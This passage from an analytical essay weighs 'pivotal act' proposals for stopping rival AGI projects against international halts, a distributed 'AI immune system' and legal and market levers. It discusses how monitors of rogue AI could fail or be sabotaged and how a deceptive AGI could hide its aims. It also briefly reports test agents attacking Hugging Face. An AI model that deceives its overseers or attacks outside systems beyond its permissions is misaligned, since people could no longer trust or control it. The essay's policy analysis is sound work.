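A second reason is that abilities tend to come together. A system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the same method works for both. One forum writer expects that an AI able to design working molecular machines would also be far better than people at breaking into computers, and could model its operators and plan around them. Another writer hoped for an AI that was superhuman at designing such machines but no better than a person at anything else dangerous. That AI might be enough for a pivotal act, so building one would cast doubt on Yudkowsky's claim.

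The third reason is that an AI system can't practise stopping every other AI project in the world. Engineers usually make a system reliable by letting it fail many times and correcting it, but people would notice the first attempt at this task. The system's good behaviour therefore has to carry over from harmless exercises to a dangerous task it has never tried, which *AGI Ruin* treats as one of the main reasons alignment is so hard.

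The dilemma is weaker than it looks because it depends on the assumption that only a lack of intelligence limits what people can do. Some useful work is within human ability but doesn't get done because it is slow or expensive. For example, an AI no cleverer than a competent engineer, but far cheaper, could check an enormous amount of software for security flaws. Yudkowsky could correctly reply that safer software doesn't prevent anyone from building an AGI, but he would then need the separate premise that defences will fail.

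Alignment research is the most interesting candidate task for a weaker system. Ngo suggested in the dialogue that AI systems will be strongly superhuman at understanding the world, and at narrower tasks such as alignment research, before they are strongly superhuman at seeking power. A commenter argued in support that people can already do useful work on alignment but not directly on a pivotal act, so there should be some range of AI ability that is high enough to speed up alignment research but too low for a pivotal act. The commenter conceded that the range might be so narrow that AI systems pass through it almost at once. Even if it is wide, faster research doesn't stop a careless rival, who would still have to learn and use the new methods.

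### What "burn all GPUs" stands for

Yudkowsky uses "burn all GPUs" mainly to test other people's alignment proposals. He asks how a proposal would help to align a system that could shut down every GPU in the world. He thinks many clever-sounding ideas fail this test, either because they would produce a system too weak for the task or because they would no longer make the system easy to align once it was strong enough.

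He also has a technical reason for not wanting anyone to carry it out. Machines that hunted for GPUs in the open would have to move across the Earth's complicated surface without hurting people or damaging vital infrastructure. Aligning an AI well enough to control them would be much harder than aligning one for the least difficult pivotal act he could see, which he didn't reveal. He considers every real candidate politically unacceptable, so in disavowing this example he isn't conceding anything to people who object to destroying other people's property.

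The secrecy makes the position hard to assess. A commenter on Critch's first essay reasoned that if the plan is workable, at least one version of it ought to look good, and he had never heard one that did. MIRI might have a version it considers too dangerous to publish, but as an outsider he had to give some weight to the possibility that its staff were deluding themselves.

In the comments on Yudkowsky's dialogue with Ngo, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked whether the team that melted the world's GPUs would have the backing of one or more major governments. If not, he expected the nearest authority to arrest the team, confiscate its AGI and put it to other uses. Yudkowsky answered that machines able to find and melt GPUs could also melt other things, or credibly threaten to. But he admitted that he saw no realistic way for anyone to get into that position, "even assuming away the alignment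 problem." He didn't expect the owners of any big AI laboratory, or the governments they answer to, to knowingly go along with a pivotal act.

The best he could suggest was that Demis Hassabis might form a sealed-off team, or make an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. He found this much easier to imagine than aligning the AI, but he did not know how to solve the political problem either.

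Wei Dai doubted that Singapore would be enough, because larger governments would be very tempted to seize the AGI and the people who built it, and a small country that had just destroyed a great deal of foreign property would be under tremendous legal and diplomatic pressure. The reply was that governments would be less inclined to threaten Singapore if its ally could find and melt arbitrary objects. That might deter an invasion, but it again requires far more than an AGI aligned for one limited task.

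Wei Dai had not realised that Yudkowsky's idea had a large political component. He worried that somebody might solve alignment by a miracle and the world would still be lost because nobody had worked on the politics.

This exchange weakens the case for direct action more than Yudkowsky seems to allow. The usual reason for bypassing institutions is that governments and companies won't act in time. But the developer is itself a company, with owners, in some government's territory. If the owners and the government would never agree to a pivotal act, pessimism about institutions counts against direct action as well. A defender can reply that the developer needs to win over only one small group, while a treaty needs many states. That is a real advantage, but describing the choice as one between acting and waiting for permission exaggerates it, because the developer needs some people's agreement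 either way.

### How long a shutdown would last

Yudkowsky agrees that destroying hardware once does not stop people from making more. When a commenter proposed a nuclear strike on every semiconductor factory on Earth, Yudkowsky refused to call it pivotal, because a generation later people would have rebuilt the factories or improved their algorithms until the old server farms could run an AGI. He considers melting the GPUs pivotal only if it also prevents anybody from building new systems with more than one networked GPU, so that AGI development remains suspended until somebody decides to unlock it.

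The commenter thought ten years would be very valuable to anyone who otherwise expected to die within six months to two years. That much time would give researchers five to twenty times as long to work on alignment. This is a fair defence of delay, provided the researchers survive the strike and its aftermath and use the time well.

A lasting ban has to address ordinary processors as well as disguised chips. Ordinary processors can do much of the work of GPUs, and a project could spread its computation over many small computers. The enforcer could destroy more kinds of computer, but supply chains and the rest of the economy depend on them, so a stricter ban does more damage. Someone replied that a team in this position would have the power to take whatever further steps it needed.

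That may well be true, but the team would then be governing the world, at least where computers are concerned, and governments have internal politics. The forum post *A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time* assumes the developer gets nearly everything it could want. A limited AI permanently removes the threat from all competing projects, and in the main scenario it also keeps the people in charge calm and sane. The post argues that those people might still have to hurry because of what it calls internal time pressure.

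In one of its scenarios, a large population of ordinary people controls the limited AI, and a two-thirds vote will permit the launch of a second, far more powerful AI with a chosen set of aims. One faction has enough votes now but loses a little support every year, so it has a reason to launch before anybody has properly examined the aims. In the main scenario, researchers have been enhancing their own intelligence in stages, and the latest group discovers that the process has changed its values. The others will take away this group's vote if they find out, so it presses for a quick launch, and as the cleverest group it may be very persuasive.

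These cases are hypothetical, written to argue that researchers should start studying the aims of powerful AI systems now, and they show only that a project could rush for internal reasons. The post does give one real example of a flaw that rushed people could miss. A prominent published proposal for the aims of such systems turned out to give extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and no one noticed this for many years.

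Readers argued over the word "pivotal" in the title, which the author later changed. One reader also commented that it may be impossible to know in advance whether an act will turn out to be pivotal. The developer's directors might therefore have to order the attack without knowing whether it would bring the lasting benefit that is supposed to justify it.

### Factories, materials and helpers

A comment on Critch's first essay raises a different problem. The commenter, who has worked on hardware and software systems, estimates that thinking of a solution was probably less than 1 per cent of the engineering effort. The rest went into building it, finding out why it didn't work, and building it again.

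An AGI might produce an excellent design very quickly, but the developer would still have to order the parts. According to the commenter, standard electronic components took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, and some later took a year or more. No existing factory runs entirely without people, so the AGI could not take one over and have it make something new. The developer would need contractors, permits and probably billions of dollars. Employees would talk and competitors would notice a large, unusual factory, so a plan that depends on surprise would be very unlikely to work.

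An attack through software needs no factory, but the commenter thinks it would be unlikely to reach every rival. The commenter compares it with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet's makers had a single kind of target and knew exactly how it was set up, yet the worm seems to have taken two states to produce, and by the commenter's best estimate it destroyed about 10 per cent of the centrifuges. A developer would have to stop every rival, and the rivals use different systems, hold spare equipment and keep backups offline.

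Yudkowsky answers that people underestimate what a much more intelligent system could do. It would find unwitting human helpers and learn from less evidence than people need. *The Problem*, an overview of the dangers of advanced AI, adds that human brains are very far from the best possible at core scientific skills. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many GPUs.

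The commenter accepts that a superintelligent system could eventually take over the world, and disputes only that it could skip the building stage. The commenter argues that even a perfect design fails if a contractor connects the wrong pins, and that some facts about physics can only be found by experiment. This seems right, since more thinking won't make a supplier deliver sooner. But a clever enough system might find a plan that needs fewer deliveries, though nobody in the exchange can say how many fewer.

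The commenter points out that the same obstacles would slow down a hostile AGI. If it also needs months or years to build what it needs, people have longer to notice it and institutions have longer to act. So if the objection is right, direct action is both harder and less urgent. A defender of direct action who rejects the objection can still call the plan feasible, but must also accept that a hostile AGI could strike with little warning.

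The developer has to find every rival and avoid killing people, whereas a hostile AGI needs only one plan to work and doesn't have to spare anybody. Practical difficulties could therefore defeat the developer's attack without stopping a hostile AGI, which would be the worst situation for someone relying on direct action.

### MIRI's turn to an international halt

Critch proposed that humanity should develop ways to destroy AI hardware in an emergency. Yudkowsky replied that this sounded "obviously impossible in real life", but said that if Critch managed it, he would applaud him and change how he spoke of pivotal acts. He suggested first getting gain-of-function research banned, which he thought would be much simpler.

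In 2023 his own organisation, MIRI, made a worldwide halt its main objective. According to its 2024 strategy update, MIRI wants the major governments to agree to stop progress towards AI smarter than people until humanity understands such systems far better and can keep them away from malicious or careless users. If governments won't agree yet, MIRI wants them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, later.

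The update says that an international agreement is so obviously difficult that until recently MIRI had "much more hope" in some solution to the spread of AGI that relied on alignment. That broad description would include using a safe AGI for a pivotal act. MIRI says it changed its mind because it had lost hope that anyone would find the technical solutions in time, and because the public and policymakers had responded to its warnings better than it expected. The US Senate majority leader, for example, opened a 2023 forum by asking the participants how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

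MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) describes the organisation as more hopeful about agreements between governments "relatively speaking", but MIRI concedes in the strategy update that its policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us". It pursues them because every other plan it knows of looks worse.

Later statements took the same line. Duleba (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, says MIRI's objective is to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that MIRI believes nothing less will prevent a catastrophe. Harlan (2024), in *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter*, reports that Bensinger disagreed with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, about whether the United States should race to build superintelligence. Bensinger wanted it to lead an international alliance to halt the technology instead. His position is notable because in 2022 he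 had considered it promising for a developer to use AGI to stop other projects, which requires reaching AGI first. MIRI's more recent draft agreement sets out the proposed halt as a treaty.

In these statements, MIRI gives up the hope of a safe first AGI but keeps most of the old argument. It still holds that dangerous know-how will spread and that stopping some projects is not enough. Duleba's "nothing less" is the same step that once led to the pivotal act, but with governments acting instead of the developer. MIRI used to claim that people could do nothing sufficient without an AGI. It now names something they could do, although it doubts that they will.

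The strategy update doesn't address what a company should do if it obtained a safe AGI anyway and governments had not acted. Someone could accept the whole update and still favour direct action in that case. But the update doesn't support a company planning for that case today, since MIRI doesn't expect alignment research to succeed in time.

MIRI also does not want the halt to last forever, and would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky both think that people should not attempt alignment at their present level of ability. They want humanity to enhance human intelligence first, perhaps by running people as software, and leave alignment to the enhanced researchers. This resembles Arbital's example of the fifty uploaded researchers, except that governments would provide the extra time.

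Lisa Thiergart of MIRI was not persuaded. In a note to the update, she wrote that she expected more from technical work on safety standards, and from influencing decision makers at the AI companies, than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Similar doubts about how quickly governments will act make direct action attractive to others.

An international halt has a different timetable, however. A developer considering an attack asks what institutions can do within its lead time, which may be only months, whereas a halt would have to come before anyone builds an AGI. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median estimate was that AGI was nine years away, and three of those years have passed.

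## The case that others should do the stopping

Like MIRI, Critch wants outsiders to act before anyone has an AGI, but he wants the leading AI company to help persuade them. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* proposes that the company show influential, neutral people what its systems can already do, so that those people can begin to regulate AI while the systems are still fairly limited.

Suppose the company has a system that finds security flaws in software much faster than human experts. The company could let a government's engineers run the system on a copy of the government's software. The engineers wouldn't need to accept any theory about AGI to find the results alarming. But they would learn much more about how powerful the system was than about whether its successors would follow instructions. The government might then want to restrict such systems, or want one of its own.

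Critch expects persuasion to get easier. In a forum comment, he writes that people can increasingly imagine disasters in which powerful AI breaks into computer systems or spreads propaganda, so extinction no longer seems so far-fetched. He encourages anyone who has given up on convincing some group to reconsider rather than turn to drastic plans.

A commenter on his first essay makes the narrower claim that a shock such as COVID-19, or the release of the language model GPT-3, may change political actors' priorities, though it won't make them any smarter. The people who benefit are those who prepared. Someone who already knew everyone at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when the pandemic began, and had factories and emergency trial designs ready, would have found it much easier to get a vaccine approved quickly. A frightening demonstration would probably work similarly. If nobody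 has drafted rules or trained inspectors beforehand, the alarm may fade before officials can act.

Critch does not specify the rules, but writes that there are "many viable options" for regulation and that technology companies should contribute help, advice and infrastructure without making all the judgement calls. One reader asked him to spell out the options. The reader also suspected that many supporters of a pivotal act also think it is unlikely to succeed, but consider regulation even less likely to, perhaps because some founders of the AI safety field were libertarians.

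Another reader objected that the word "legitimate", which Critch had used to describe regulatory efforts, was ambiguous. The reader pointed out that someone who called a new COVID test illegitimate during the pandemic might have meant that it didn't work, that it had side effects, or that the FDA hadn't approved it. Critch called this his favourite piece of feedback and now writes instead of evidence that supports regulation by "a broader base of consensual actors", so he cares more about how many parties have agreed than about whether one of them holds an official title.

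### Who should hold the emergency switch

Critch accepts that somebody should be able to destroy AI hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers are not the ones planning and building the weapons. He would prefer non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses that somebody could deploy widely and quickly. These pulses target equipment, so they do less damage to everything else than explosives or a brainwashing campaign. He thinks this advantage is the main reason well-intentioned people adopt the idea, including the version that gives the job to developers.

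Critch objects to that version partly because having such a plan does harm long before anyone uses it. He also objects to the attack itself. Invading other people's property is already dangerous when humans do it, and an AGI may be deceptive or misaligned in ways nobody understands. He applies this even to an AGI that only prescribes the attack and leaves people to carry it out. A general who destroys a data centre because an AGI recommended it has to trust the AGI almost as much as a developer who lets the AGI destroy it.

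An emergency power would also be used in different cases from direct action. A developer following the three-step argument attacks every rival, whereas Critch reserves the emergency power for cases such as a leaked AGI or an irresponsible nation. A leak is fairly clear-cut, but somebody has to decide which nations are irresponsible, and a government could easily decide that a competitor is. Critch says that some institution could have the job of preparing for such cases but doesn't say which one. An army has experience in making sure that weapons are used only on orders, but it answers to only one government.

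### The immune system, imposed or built in parts

*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* distinguishes a decisive result from the way people bring it about. Critch accepts that humanity needs a large change of course, but he objects to relying on a single person, institution or AI system to make the whole change.

Building his "AI immune system", the more secure internet with pulse emitters to disable rogue AIs, could be either a pivotal act or a pivotal process, even with identical machinery. It is a pivotal act if one institution imposes the whole system, and a pivotal process if several states and companies each contribute a part, for example by designing the emitters or installing them in their own territory.

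Countries that have to install their own emitters can refuse or correct the system along the way. They can first ask how the emitters work, or wait to see whether a neighbour's go wrong. If the project stalls halfway, the participants at least have a more secure internet. When one institution imposes the system, the others may learn of a mistake only when their computers stop working.

Critch concedes that reaching a result through many actors is usually harder. He thinks this case is an exception, because a lone institution trying to change the whole world would constantly alarm everybody else. He thinks a pivotal process is safer and more practical to attempt, but he doesn't predict that it will succeed.

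Critch also argues from a premise he shares with Yudkowsky, that no AI can be both weak enough to be harmless and strong enough to stop every other AGI project. Yudkowsky concludes that the developer needs a powerful and well-aligned system, but Critch concludes that nobody should seek so much power alone. Critch's conclusion helps only if many participants, each with limited powers, can together do what no limited system can do by itself.

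Critch asks readers to assume that the immune system would work. In the comments, a hardware and software engineer asked how it would recognise a rogue AI. The same suspicious activity might come from criminals, an intelligence agency, or a security researcher running a test.

The engineer was more hopeful about protecting the monitors from attack. Many separate machines could watch network traffic, each limited to sending simple alerts in a fixed format to a central computer with no connection to the wider internet. People would review every alert before any response.

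Another commenter replied that the detection software would face a problem however its designers built it:

- If it is imprecise and quick to react, it will shut down innocent computers.
- If it is imprecise and slow to react, it will miss a rogue AI.
- If it is precise but never updated, its designers must have solved a very hard problem once and for all, without the newest AI to test it on.
- If it is precise because engineers keep updating it, every update is a chance for an error or for sabotage.

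Neither of them was convinced that anyone knew what behaviour would count as evidence of a rogue AI.

A false alarm would be serious, since the emitters damage equipment. The engineer compared them to missiles and asked what a system in the United States would do about a suspected AI in China or Russia. Dividing the system among states partly answers this, because each state would operate the emitters on its own soil and nobody would have to fire across a border. National teams could also write their own detectors, which would be less likely to share a flaw. But this system would not protect anyone from an AI in a country that has refused to join, or that has joined and won't act.

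### What a safe AGI could do for institutions

If a developer uses its AGI to attack its rivals, outsiders see the AGI's work only after the damage is done. An institution that uses the AGI can check at least some of the work before relying on it, though how much it must take on trust depends on the task.

The AGI's least demanding role is to serve as evidence. Officials can choose a task, run the AGI on their own isolated computers and observe the results. They have to trust that nobody rigged the test, but not that the AGI is safe, and misbehavior would only strengthen the case for regulation. They need more trust if the AGI makes claims about another project, such as that a rival's model is hiding its aims. In that case, officials should be able to repeat the analysis without the AGI, because its developer would profit from the rival's closure.

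The AGI could also advise governments, draft laws, and propose compromises between states with different goals. People can read a draft clause by clause and show it to their own lawyers. But a system much better at law than its readers might leave a loophole for its developer that none of them notice, and the risk grows as drafts get longer and more technical. If the advice were a list of companies to close, Critch's worry about an AGI that prescribes an attack would also apply, and a minister shouldn't sign the list unless they can defend it without citing the AGI.

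Inspectors might use the AGI to look for dangerous training runs. The forum user aogara, who debated Bensinger, suggests AI-assisted monitoring as one way to keep the world safe once the leading companies are all building aligned systems. Even if the inspectors trust the AGI, an inspected company may fear that it will pass secrets to its developer, a competitor, and foreign governments may fear that it will overlook projects in the developer's home country. The inspectors could run their own copy with no connection to the developer, compare its results with those of a second system, and have people make every decision about shutting projects down. Even with these precautions, an AGI that only appeared safe could do great damage by hiding another dangerous system.

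Finally, the developer could offer the AGI's benefits to countries that accept inspection, as Karnofsky's imagined monitoring body does. How much trust this requires depends on what the countries receive. A vaccine designed by the AGI can go through the same trials as any other, so a hospital can use it without trusting the AGI. A government that runs the AGI in its ministries has to trust it a great deal, because a hidden flaw would spread to every member country at once. The government also has to trust the developer not to withdraw the service in a dispute. If governments can get most of the benefit from products they can test, they have a good reason to start with those.

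### Yudkowsky's demand for details

In his reply to the immune system proposal, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters. He also asked what a "way more secure" internet meant, and whether AGIs with superhuman skill at security would have to rewrite the world's software so that nobody could break in, even through flaws in the chips. He asked whether the plan included using AI drones to kill political leaders who opposed it, to spare civilians, and how anyone could be sure the "world dictatorship" controlling the drones would stay friendly to its citizens. He referred Critch to "Politics and the English Language", George Orwell's essay on how vague language makes terrible things easier to accept.

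There is a serious argument behind the sarcasm. Reliably stopping every dangerous project requires knowing what the world's computers are doing and overruling any state that won't cooperate, even if many institutions share the work. If a hundred governments jointly coerce one more, they are still using force. Distributing the work may even make this harder to see, since each participant describes only its own part.

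Another reader restated the dispute in terms of the *Overton window*, the range of policies that people consider acceptable at a given time. On this reading, Critch claims that humanity can reach a decisive result without ever leaving the window, and Yudkowsky answers that the immune system isn't an example of this. A more extreme version of Yudkowsky's position would be that every practical route leaves the window at some point.

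Yudkowsky is right that the immune system is frightening once the details are filled in. But Critch never promised a route without force, and he openly wants emergency means of destroying hardware. His claim is about who uses them and with whose agreement. A state that disables a computer on its own territory under its own laws is doing something like police work, while coercing another state is much closer to war. How alarming the immune system is therefore depends largely on how many states hold out, and on whether anything short of an attack would stop their projects. Critch's example doesn't include a world dictatorship, so Yudkowsky would have to show that the system can't work without one.

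The same questions apply to the worldwide halt that MIRI now supports, which would also need monitoring and a policy for states that refuse. Yudkowsky's objection is a good reason to demand details of any such plan, but it can't by itself show that a lone developer would do better.

### Bensinger's case for keeping acts on the table

Bensinger replied to Critch at greater length. He welcomed discussion of pivotal processes and said that people should obviously choose one if it turned out to be the most likely to succeed. He objected to looking at nothing else, for four reasons:

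- He guesses that the world will need some local, discrete act, even if it is much less extreme than melting every GPU.
- The problem is already so hard, and so few solutions might work, that people shouldn't discard any in advance.
- A plan with many steps and participants can come to resemble a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly elaborate device for a simple job. It gets harder to find the step that actually saves the world, and to spot its flaws.
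- More participants also bring design by committee and delay, which could doom a plan that would otherwise have worked.

His preferred example is close to Arbital's uploaded researchers, except that the fast-running copies track AGI projects around the world and intervene in particular ones before they become dangerous. He considers this more "surgical" than destroying property on a large scale. aogara found it much more reasonable than burning all GPUs, but couldn't see how the copies would discover every project or what they would do to stop one. aogara also doubted that the technology would arrive in time, because running a human brain as software probably requires experiments on brains that early AGIs won't have access to. If the copies broke into even one laboratory's computers, that would be a forcible shutdown by Critch's definition.

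Bensinger also worried that Critch was making the subject taboo. Even if there were only a 10 per cent chance that a pivotal act would be necessary, refusing to discuss such acts would mean giving up on those cases. A company that found it needed one would then rush into a plan nobody had examined, when people could have spent decades thinking about it. A commenter who disagreed with Bensinger put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at 2 to 5 per cent. Since human survival is at stake, even 2 per cent would justify careful discussion. But it would not justify a company in adopting such a plan, and Critch objects mainly to companies' plans.

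The most useful point in Bensinger's reply is that calling an action "safer" can mean either that it is less likely to *cause* a disaster or that a disaster is less likely to *follow*. His example is the FDA, which he says banned COVID-19 testing in the United States early in the pandemic. The ban reduced the harm that tests could do, but the lack of testing led to much more harm. Likewise, an AGI project that waits for many institutions may lower its own chance of destroying the world, only for someone else to destroy it in the meantime.

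Bensinger favours sane, non-adversarial ways of slowing the whole field today, but he worries about delays once a careful project is building and aligning its AGI. He expects some AGI to destroy the world within a few years of that point unless a pivotal act or process has finished first, and he expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones. Any extra step at that stage takes time the careful project needs, and may tempt it to cut corners on safety.

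Critch's claim that a process is "safer" needs to cover both meanings, and he argues mostly for the first. But the FDA example makes direct action look better than it should. The worst result of a faulty COVID test was minor compared with the pandemic, so the ban did much more harm than it prevented. An attack using an AGI that turned out to be misaligned could be as bad as the catastrophe it was meant to prevent. Any comparison of the two routes has to count both the harm an attack might cause and the harm that might follow from waiting.

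### Whether small changes add up

Another commenter replied to Bensinger that thinking in terms of acts makes people overlook gradual change. People search for one powerful event, the commenter argued, and ignore a process with, say, an 80 per cent chance of getting 20 per cent of AI developers a year to take safety seriously. They also don't ask which small shifts would together move the whole industry.

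Suppose this process wins over a fifth of the remaining developers each year. Then 36 per cent of developers take safety seriously after two years, about 67 per cent after five, and about 89 per cent after ten. The industry changes almost completely without any single year looking pivotal. But about one developer in ten is still unconvinced after a decade, and on Yudkowsky's view a single unsafe system is enough to kill everyone. The gradual process would still make the problem much easier, since a regulator could concentrate on the few remaining developers, and most of the industry might support the regulator.

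The commenter who compared AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power station suggests that such gradual pressure could come from profit, professional culture and practical usefulness. If aligned systems perform better, or alignment research helps companies design competitive products, developers will want alignment for their own reasons. The world could then become safer without any event that people recognised as important at the time. The commenter didn't claim that these incentives would be enough by themselves.

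Bensinger answers that the first commenter has misunderstood him, and that he isn't claiming history usually moves in jumps. He compares a pivotal act to a specific key for a specific lock, so how rare such keys are doesn't matter if the door won't open without one. He also says that complexity is a drawback to weigh, but doesn't rule a plan out.

The comparison with a key assumes what he needs to prove, because people who favour gradual change think there are other ways to open the door. They also need to explain where the small changes lead. Another participant in the debate argued that many vague plans sound helpful but would not get the world out of danger even if people carried out all of them. A defender of pivotal processes therefore needs at least a rough estimate of how many projects the combined measures would stop, and how soon.

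### Trading technical ability for political ability

Another comment on Critch's first essay proposes a middle position, that technical and political ability can partly replace each other. Someone who could build a planet-sized aligned AI in a basement would need nobody's consent. A ruler who had already taken over the world would need no advanced technology, because an order would be enough. Neither case is plausible, so any realistic plan needs some of each ability, and the less it has of one, the more it needs of the other.

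Critch liked this, because the discussion had been treating it as a choice between two extremes. He had thought of writing about a similar trade-off, between doing the most good alone and respecting other people's boundaries and consent. He thinks technical ability contributes more to doing good alone, and political ability more to respecting boundaries and consent.

Four plans from this debate show roughly how the trade works:

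| Plan | What the technology has to do | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The developer destroys its rivals' hardware | Disable hardware everywhere, prevent replacement and hold off armies | A small team, and anyone able to stop it from within |
| Uploaded researchers watch other projects and intervene | Run human minds as software and find every dangerous project | A small group at first, and more people as interventions continue |
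| States and companies build an immune system in parts | Recognise a rogue AI and resist tampering | Every state whose territory it has to cover |
| States ban GPUs outside one central project | Track chips with present methods | Nearly every government, for as long as the ban lasts |

Political ability is attractive mainly because it lets people use a weaker AI. The commenter argues that a potentially dangerous AI should have as little power as its job allows, just as a phone app should have no more permissions than it needs. For example, engineers could remove computer code from the training data of a model that doesn't have to write programs. An AI that helps inspectors check records of chip sales needs far fewer abilities than one that fights armies, so its developer has a much easier alignment problem. The commenter expects every alignment method to fail if the AI is powerful enough,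 but a better method may still make a somewhat stronger system safe to use.

Neither ability completely replaces the other. If nobody knows how to recognise a rogue AI, a treaty signed by every government won't help inspectors find one. And as Wei Dai pointed out to Yudkowsky, a team with extraordinary technology still has to avoid arrest before it can use that technology. One ability can also damage the other. A demonstration may win a developer allies, but if the system looks like a weapon, the demonstration may also convince other governments that they need one.

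A safe AGI might increase its developer's technical ability within days, but competitors, and officials who have never heard from the developer, will not trust it that quickly. A developer that wants to rely on them therefore has to start building trust long before it has an AGI.

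## Legal and market means of stopping a dangerous project

A developer that has earned some trust still needs someone with the power to act on its evidence. At the end of 2026, a few officials have such power, mostly over products already on sale. Suppliers, customers and competitors can also slow a project down, but competition law limits what they may agree to do together.

### What officials can order

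The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the broadest powers. The EU's AI Act covers *general-purpose models*, which can do many different tasks, and has its strictest rules for models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to be in this class if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

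A developer worried about another company's model can send its evidence to the European Commission's AI Office, or to the panel of independent scientists whose formal alerts may prompt an evaluation. The developer can't order an evaluation itself. The model's provider has a right to answer before the Commission fines it, so a contested case could easily take months.

The Act also excludes most research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This gap is serious because a dangerous AGI could do damage from inside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, about 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model.

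American states have so far relied mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. It exempts companies with gross revenue below $500 million a year, according to Anthropic, which supported the bill. The state's attorney general can seek penalties for violations, but the law gives nobody the power to halt a training run. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits from 2028.

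The revenue threshold protects start-ups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. A secretive laboratory could raise billions from investors, train a very capable model and sell nothing.

Officials have more influence over OpenAI than over most companies, because OpenAI needed their consent to restructure. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured 20 concessions. One requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions. An attorney general with evidence that the directors were ignoring a danger could therefore argue that they had broken an agreement, which is easier than arguing from a forecast of harm.

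Courts can act faster than regulators. An American judge can issue a temporary restraining order within days, sometimes before hearing the other side. But the person asking must have a legal claim of their own and show that serious harm is imminent. A competitor concerned about a general risk to humanity will struggle to meet either condition. An attorney general is better placed to sue for the public, but would still have to persuade the judge to restrain a company for something its next model might do.

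Liability works more slowly, since an injured person sues after the harm. The prospect of paying damages may make a company more careful, but its effect is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns, and no one could sue if the company's AGI killed everyone.

### Chips, cloud services and money

The US Commerce Department can restrict a foreign project's supply of chips before the project has released anything. It can require a licence for sales of advanced chips to a country or a named company, and can impose the requirement within days by writing to the manufacturer. The restriction takes much longer to affect the project, because the chips the project already has keep working. The project may also smuggle in more chips or rent them in a third country.

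Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wants better protection against the theft of models and against unauthorised distillation, in which one developer trains a model on the outputs of another's. Without these protections, a project short of chips could copy abilities it lacks the chips to develop.

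These limits have not produced a long lead. Doctorow (2026), in *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products*, puts Chinese *open-weight* models about four months behind the best American ones. The makers of an open-weight model publish its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download and run it.

A rival that rents its computers depends on a cloud company, which can suspend it within hours for breaking the terms of service. But the rival may find another supplier, and the largest projects have their own data centres. Cloud companies may also be reluctant to act because they own parts of the AI companies they supply. The newsletter aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*, says Microsoft owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI and has rights to OpenAI's intellectual property through 2032. Microsoft would damage its own investment by cutting OpenAI off.

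A supplier acting alone can usually refuse a customer. But if the developer persuades all the suppliers to agree to refuse its rival, the rival can call this an illegal boycott.

Investors can decline to finance a project's next model, but they have little influence over a project that has just raised a very large sum. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

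Customers can leave even faster than investors. Doctorow asked makers of AI-powered gadgets what they would do if their chatbot supplier raised its prices, and all of them said they could switch with a click. They could switch as easily if the supplier's model seemed unsafe. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, believes companies have a strong incentive to correct their models' behaviour because nobody will buy a dangerous product.

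Zuckerberg's argument works for faults that customers notice. If a model served them well but had hidden harmful aims, they would have no reason to leave. Easy switching also hurts a careful company, because its customers can move to a competitor that releases a better model sooner.

Insurers have a reason to look for hidden faults, and could demand an audit before they cover a company. But a rich company could go without insurance. Insurers also have little reason to charge for the risk of extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim.

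Amodei hopes that competition can reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. After a few such conversations, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. This approach may well improve the industry's habits, but it can't stop a company that doesn't care about losing those recruits.

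### OpenAI's promise to step aside

A competitor could also withdraw from the race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

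Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI would still keep its promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) reported in April that the company had adopted new principles and would no longer do so, but the charter containing the promise was still on OpenAI's website in late June.

Even if OpenAI keeps the promise, it decides for itself whether the leader is safe enough to deserve help. The promise would help a careful leader that needed more time, because it would remove one competitor and might add that competitor's staff and chips. It would not restrain a careless leader or the other companies in the race. An agreement to carry it out might also be illegal, since one competitor would be promising another not to compete.

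Buying a rival is more reliable, because the developer can then close the project. But the rival has to be for sale, and competition authorities can delay or block the purchase. The rival's researchers may also resign and start again elsewhere. For a state project, the developer would need to persuade a government to sell.

### Why competitors can't simply agree to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow or pause its development if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against such an agreement.

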